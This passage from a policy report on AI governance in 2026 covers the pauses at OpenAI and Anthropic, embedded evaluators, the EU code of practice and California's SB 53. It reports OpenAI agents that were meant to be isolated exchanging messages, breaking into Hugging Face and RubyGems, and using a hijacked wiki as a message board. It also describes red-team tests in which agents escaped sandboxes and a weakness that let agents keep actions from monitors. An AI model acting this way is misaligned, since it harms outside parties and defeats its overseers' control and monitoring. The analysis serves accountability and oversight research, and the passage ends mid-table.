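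METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He is more worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore its instructions, might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast based on a competitor's accident, but he also says similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and other AI companies.

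The incident exposed a gap in the safety frameworks. A threshold for release can't prevent harm that a model causes before release, and this harm came from a test of the kind the frameworks require. The Seoul text covers risks during training only "as appropriate". The victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew its model had caused it, whatever OpenAI was legally obliged to report.

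Outside investigators had little time to find out more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six in total. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

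Other lapses later came to light. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim.

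### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both leading companies then slowed parts of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered training for models intended for release, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

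Another failure followed in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

OpenAI used the September pause to test its own defences by having teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, some of which relied on previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could easily use while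 hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses, barred its training systems from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October. One of the flaws was in a compression tool that many websites use, so the work also benefited other companies.

Outsiders could not check most of this as it happened. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

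### How much the pauses prove

The companies did make real sacrifices. OpenAI did not train its most capable models for eleven days, despite a close race with Anthropic, and gave up the sales that a new model would have brought in October. No regulator had ordered either step. On a simple reading of the two-firm game, a company in OpenAI's position would have carried on and hoped that nothing worse happened.

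However, the pauses also served OpenAI's own interests. A company whose agents attack other businesses faces lawsuits, angry customers and possible damage to its own systems, so it would have good reason to stop and repair its defences even if it cared only about profit. The harder case is a model that is profitable and under control but might help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The shelved release comes closer to that case, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release a model that exceeds its authority.

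A framework is supposed to make a company act when a test shows danger, before anyone is harmed. In the summer of 2026, however, the main pauses came after agents had broken into another company, and the September pause followed a further escape. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did act on internal tests. That decision is the best evidence that voluntary restraint can work in advance, though it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was under intense scrutiny.

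OpenAI also decided alone when to pause training, which repairs were sufficient and when to resume. Rost treats an organisation as accountable if others can see what it does and a competent body can make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. The public learned something about the pauses, mostly afterwards, but nobody outside the company had the authority to question or reverse the decision to resume. Voluntary commitments by developers have the weakest design of the six AI governance arrangements Rost compares, yet he regards them as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems.

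### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei proposed a partial remedy. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with about the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

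Amodei justified the proposal by acknowledging that, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) highlights this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The study of the White House commitments had the same weakness, because it could score only what companies chose to publish.

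Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
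|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic may require limited redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Employees may speak to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in categories the two agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what the redaction covers.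 This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is confidential.

OpenAI's arrangements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, are more limited. The company divided the work among four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models try to undermine attempts to control them | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold some information |
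| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| METR | Two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such work |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

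Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately is unlikely to do so. Tomek Korbak accused the company of quietly retreating from a promise it could not keep. He was one of three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed, and had been the contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

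OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Evaluators can ask to interview more employees, and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the team be allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Readers of the team's report will therefore be able to learn what the team could not examine, which they could not learn from the companies' own reports.

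Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and gives OpenAI credit for a step that nobody forced it to take, but he says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Whether OpenAI acted freely is debatable, because it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord of September and announced them in the same week that California sued. By early December Mowshowitz had concluded that neither company was providing the full access an employee has, since even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect.

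Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors answer to the state, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and set the terms, and either company could decline to renew an arrangement after a harsh report. This gives evaluators who want to be renewed a reason to soften their criticism. Independent funding and the right to complain publicly about redactions reduce this pressure, but they don't let the evaluator stop a training run.

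### Why Amodei wants coordination and law

Amodei's plan started with embedded evaluators. The second part was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, and the third was for governments to seek an agreement that included China. His reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which could make systems improve faster than people can learn to control them. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

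The plan depends on coordination because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In September, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators but not to slowing down alone, which would put it at a much greater disadvantage. This is consistent with its decision in February to make its pledge to pause conditional on having a lead.

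Amodei thinks one company's example can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Altman's quick response to the proposal for embedded evaluators supports him, since OpenAI had no public plan for such evaluators before Anthropic announced one. But what OpenAI delivered two months later shows the limits of this influence, because a company can match its rival's announcement without matching the substance, and job candidates may not notice the difference.

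Some forms of coordination would need government help, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break the law. In September that help looked unlikely. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some readers also suspected the plan was marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that companies should set standards together in the meantime because "passing laws can take time".

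By November Amodei was asking for legislation more directly. His second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed at which AI improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic said it had begun to follow these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise the steps over time. Amodei still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

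Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that reports and audits will change what companies do unless a bad result has consequences. The major developers already test their models before release and give outside testers access, so a law that required only this would add little. He also can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a reluctant company, such as xAI or Meta, to game. A company that wanted to comply in name only could produce a long report, pass it to an auditor of its choice, and release the model on schedule.

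## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU already has part of the law that Amodei asked for in November 2026. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, but developers that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements if they offer these models in the EU.

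### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's first set of duties covers all general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines counts models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and that can generate language, images or video. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, their developers must:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
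- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Some models also carry "systemic risk", which is the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. For these, *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming;
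- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

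Article 55 requires tests that reflect "the state of the art" and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Act leaves those details to the code, much as Thomas proposes for the United States.

The low threshold may become disproportionate as more models exceed it. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability.

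### The safety framework and the model report

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and its copyright chapter deals with training data. The safety and security chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risk, applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signatories to the safety chapter must write a safety framework. Many already had one under the Seoul commitments, but the code is more precise about its contents. The framework must set out:

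1. the points during a model's development at which the company will run quick evaluations;
2. the levels of risk it distinguishes, called tiers, and its reasons for treating a level as acceptable;
3. the safeguards it would need at each tier;
4. when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far;
5. whether governments and other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead;
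6. who in the company is responsible for managing the risk;
7. how it will update the framework.

The fourth item, a forecast, gives the AI Office some warning before dangerous capabilities appear. The company must also explain every change to its framework in a log, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly.

The second document, a model report, shows how the company applied its framework to a particular model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, describes the assessment behind the report. Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. It would first identify the systemic risks, which by default include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It would then describe how an attacker might use the model. After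 testing the model and bringing in independent evaluators, it would estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. If the risk exceeded the level its framework accepts, it would add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the model. The developer would send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary.

Papadatos considers this a large improvement on what companies were doing in 2025. No company's framework then covered all four risks properly. Meta's omitted loss of control, and Anthropic's did not cover cyberattacks comprehensively. Few companies estimated how likely a harm was, because most only compared test results with a capability threshold.

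But each company still decides how much risk to accept, so two signatories could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody knows enough about AI risks to set a comparable number with confidence.

Even the procedural parts of the code need interpretation. The code calls for companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of this passage and a checklist for applying it.

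### Whether signing creates a presumption of conformity

Commentators often write that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the law. Papadatos makes this claim too. The Act contradicts it. Articles 53 and 55 use nearly the same words to distinguish three positions:

| What the developer follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
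| A harmonised standard (a European technical standard made at the Commission's request) | A presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| A code of practice | The developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
| Neither | The developer must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses |

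Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the Commission's web page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the code's statement of objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, says that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow it and still be in breach of the Act.

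The distinction affects who bears the burden of proof. With a presumption of conformity, the Commission would need evidence that a developer was breaking the law despite following the standard. A signatory of the code still has to show that it complies, though it knows what kind of evidence the Commission will accept.

In practice the gap is smaller because of how the European Commission plans to use its powers. In its *General FAQ* (2025) on the code, the Commission says that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. Neither statement prevents it from investigating a signatory.

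Non-signatories have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's. It says they may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. The code therefore becomes the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it, much as the National Audit Office found with official guidance in Britain.

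Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign again when it updates the code. Under the White House commitments, a similar right would have let a company abandon its promises altogether. A company that withdraws from the code remains subject to Articles 53 and 55 and has to find another way to show that it complies. That gives it a reason to stay, although it could still refuse an updated code that it thought too strict.

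### Who signed and who refused

The day before the duties took effect, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms that are unlikely to develop a frontier model soon.

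xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and has to show in some other way that it meets those duties. For catastrophic risk this matters little, since xAI accepted the chapter that deals with it.

Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His second complaint has some basis. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but does not mention outside evaluators, whereas the code does. But the Act relies on a code to spell out its broad terms, and a code that merely repeated them would help nobody. The complaint about uncertainty is less persuasive, because a company that refuses the code has to convince the Commission that it complies with the Act using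 its own arguments, without knowing in advance which ones the Commission will accept.

The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. These absences would be serious gaps in coverage under a purely voluntary code, but the AI Act narrows them because its duties apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act may be harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Europe.

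### The charge that industry weakened the code

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The AI Office consulted more than 1,400 stakeholders. The companies that would have to follow the code could comment on each draft, as could academics and civil society groups. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the two-month delay in publication to substantive disagreements among the stakeholders.

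The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something definite to check, and said not to expect them in the final version. It said the drafters had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Reports can give the AI Office more detail than an indicator would, but they are harder to compare across companies. The draft also had 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The lower count alone doesn't show that the code requires less, because the drafters could have combined commitments without removing what they required.

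In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally that the AI Act relies on industry to govern itself through codes and standards, and that developers' wide discretion and role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Companies were pressing for lighter rules. Papadatos mentions a letter from 46 chief executives who wanted a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models, as well as objections from the US government.

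This pressure does not prove that lobbying weakened any particular clause. The experts who led the safety chapter acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but call the result the best framework of its kind in the world, though they are judging their own work. The comparison with companies' earlier frameworks supports their claim better, since the code requires outside evaluation and covers risks that those frameworks omitted.

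Meta thinks the code demands too much, while other critics think it leaves too much to developers. Both could be right, because the code adds procedures that the Act does not spell out but lets companies make the most important decision, which is how much risk is acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

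EU legislators postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, including the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still took effect in August. This backstop to the code therefore stayed in place while governments in Europe and the United States were trying to reduce the burden of AI rules.

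The AI Office used its new powers within three weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these developers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August, but thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to be ready. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

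As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a developer of general-purpose models or ordered a recall by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to finish an investigation, so the lack of fines or recalls is only weak evidence of how strict it will be.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, as at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from the leading developers although it has no regulations to enforce. A small office is likely to rely on the signatories' own reports. The American nuclear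 regulator also relied partly on an industry body, INPO, but INPO sent its own inspectors to each plant.

### When a developer must report an incident

Incident reporting is a hard test of the European system, because the AI Office often can't know that something has gone wrong unless the developer tells it. Under the code, signatories report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. Signatories then send updates every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

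All this depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that the Act defines the term only for AI systems. A system is a product set up for some use, and a model is one component of it. Legislators wrote the definition before they added the rules on general-purpose models, and did not adapt it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

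- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This suits a faulty medical device better than a cyberattack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Harm to property was the only plausible ground for requiring a report, but "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

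The Commission's guidelines try to close this gap by covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters out of a secure environment. The code likewise requires a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to such a breach. The Institute for Law & AI reads the guidelines as covering attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because they mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself.

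The argument for this broader reading is that incident reports are meant to alert regulators to dangers they can't otherwise see, and that EU courts interpret laws in the light of their purpose. But neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, so a court might hesitate to uphold a fine for failing to report something that the Act's definition seems to exclude. The commitment in the code to report cyberattacks may therefore have weaker legal support than most of the other commitments.

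OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not an earlier one. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described the attack at the time, before OpenAI's role was public. The malicious code targeted RubyGems' own developers, and the registry had to stop accepting new users while its security team spent hours dealing with the attack.

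The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI stayed silent. The company could argue that attempted theft is not yet a serious breach, and it is unclear under the rules whether a near miss counts. OpenAI also had little to fear in May because the Commission could not yet impose fines. But the attack disrupted a service that many programmers rely on. Had OpenAI reported it, the AI Office would have learned two months before the Hugging Face incident that the company's agents were capable of attacking outsiders.

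Other cases suggest that RubyGems was not an isolated oversight. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office. Its agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A hijacked wiki may not be a serious incident under any reading of the Act, but the agents' behaviour resembled what came before the attack on Hugging Face.

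The Institute for Law & AI proposes that the Commission amend its guidelines to say that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and that near misses count when they reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests rewarding companies that report. The code already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but in aviation those who report are also protected from sanctions. Clearer rules would help most with companies that want to comply. A company could still hide an incident, although the whistleblower channel makes this riskier.

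### Models that a company uses only internally

The code may also not cover models that never reach customers. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Papadatos concludes that the code does not cover models a company uses only for its own AI research. He considers this a crucial gap, because a developer could lose control of such a model before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

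The AI Act is unclear about when it applies to models that have not been released. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Act might apply to a frontier model that a company uses in its daily work. It probably does not apply to a research model that stays in a laboratory in California, since the developer has not supplied it to anyone in the EU. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement has to wait until its release.

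The main attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act. If so, OpenAI had to include the internal model in its report, because omitting the main attacker would have left out the most relevant information. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

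The Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring reports on internal models whenever they have a substantial and foreseeable effect within the EU, but admits that the Act may not support this. An explicit amendment would be safer but would raise a difficult question of jurisdiction, because the EU would be supervising experiments in other countries with models that nobody had offered for sale in Europe.

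### The six conditions

Of the six conditions for a voluntary code, the European system best meets the requirement for a statutory backstop. The law is already in force, so the backstop doesn't depend on future legislation. Coverage is also good, because the Act binds Meta and other non-signatories that offer models in the EU, though it may not cover models a company uses only internally. The promises are only partly specific. Each company has to produce defined documents on a schedule, but it chooses the level of risk it will accept.

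The code's provisions for independent checking are stronger than those in the White House or Seoul commitments, because it requires outside evaluators and the AI Office can demand access to a model. How much the office checks will depend on its staff. A breach can now lead to a fine, but the Commission has yet to show that it will impose one. Learning from failures is the condition the code is least certain to meet. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, but it can learn only from the incidents it hears about, and OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

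## State laws that make US developers publish and follow their own safety plans

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, seven months before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models. Several leading American developers are based in the state, and Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) points out that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. SB 53 is therefore the closest thing these companies have to a national rule. Like the EU's code, it relies on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. But the code specifies in some detail what a framework must contain, whereas SB 53 mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan and follow it.

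### Why California chose disclosure

An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency. It would also have made their legal liability clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Several of the largest developers fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

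A group of experts then advised the state on what to do instead. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, quotes their view that rules should be "commensurate with the associated risk", which is the proportionality principle. The experts also considered outside risk evaluations especially important because developers don't always volunteer information about their safety practices.

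California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. The legislature had softened the bill to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### What developers must do

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which must:

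1. publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased weights;
2. follow that framework, and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with their reasons;
3. publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments;
4. report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them;
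5. send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months;
6. protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 is binding, but it is still light-touch regulation because the state does not decide how safe a model must be. The law sets no capability threshold, prescribes no test, and requires no licence. Most large developers had already promised to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments, so the law adds fairly little to their costs. Its main effect is to let the state attorney general enforce the framework.

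Requiring companies to follow their own safety plans can penalise those that make specific promises. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that gives an amateur meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider further safeguards" in that situation. If both then release models that give equally dangerous help, the first has broken the law but the second probably hasn't. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their promises vague, although customers and researchers who read a vague framework may trust the company less.

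A company can also lawfully weaken its plan if it explains the change. In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The pledge may never have had legal force, because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for SB 53. Either way, publication let critics object to the change but did not oblige Anthropic to keep the pledge.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

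The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, which should stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If that was right, OpenAI had broken state law as well as its own policy.

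In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company gave two defences. First, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point, but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Second, it said the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

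Critics disputed both parts. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that was one of three organisations behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. He did not find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and said OpenAI should have settled any doubt about the rule before the release.

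OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, because a model that can find flaws in software but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to evade its developer. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it when a valuable product was ready for release, and supplied the evidence that the product complied. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require them to read safety frameworks that way.

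The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI that November, but over attacks by the company's agents. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

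Whoever was right, the dispute shows some value in making frameworks binding. Under the White House commitments, a similar complaint would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation. Here the company had to defend how it read particular words, because a regulator might later examine that reading. An independent assessor with access to the test results could have helped settle whether the model was autonomous, but the law did not require one.

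### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in was a critical safety incident in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 defines the term narrowly. Its definition has four categories, and the break-in plainly falls outside three of them.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
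|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No: nobody was hurt |
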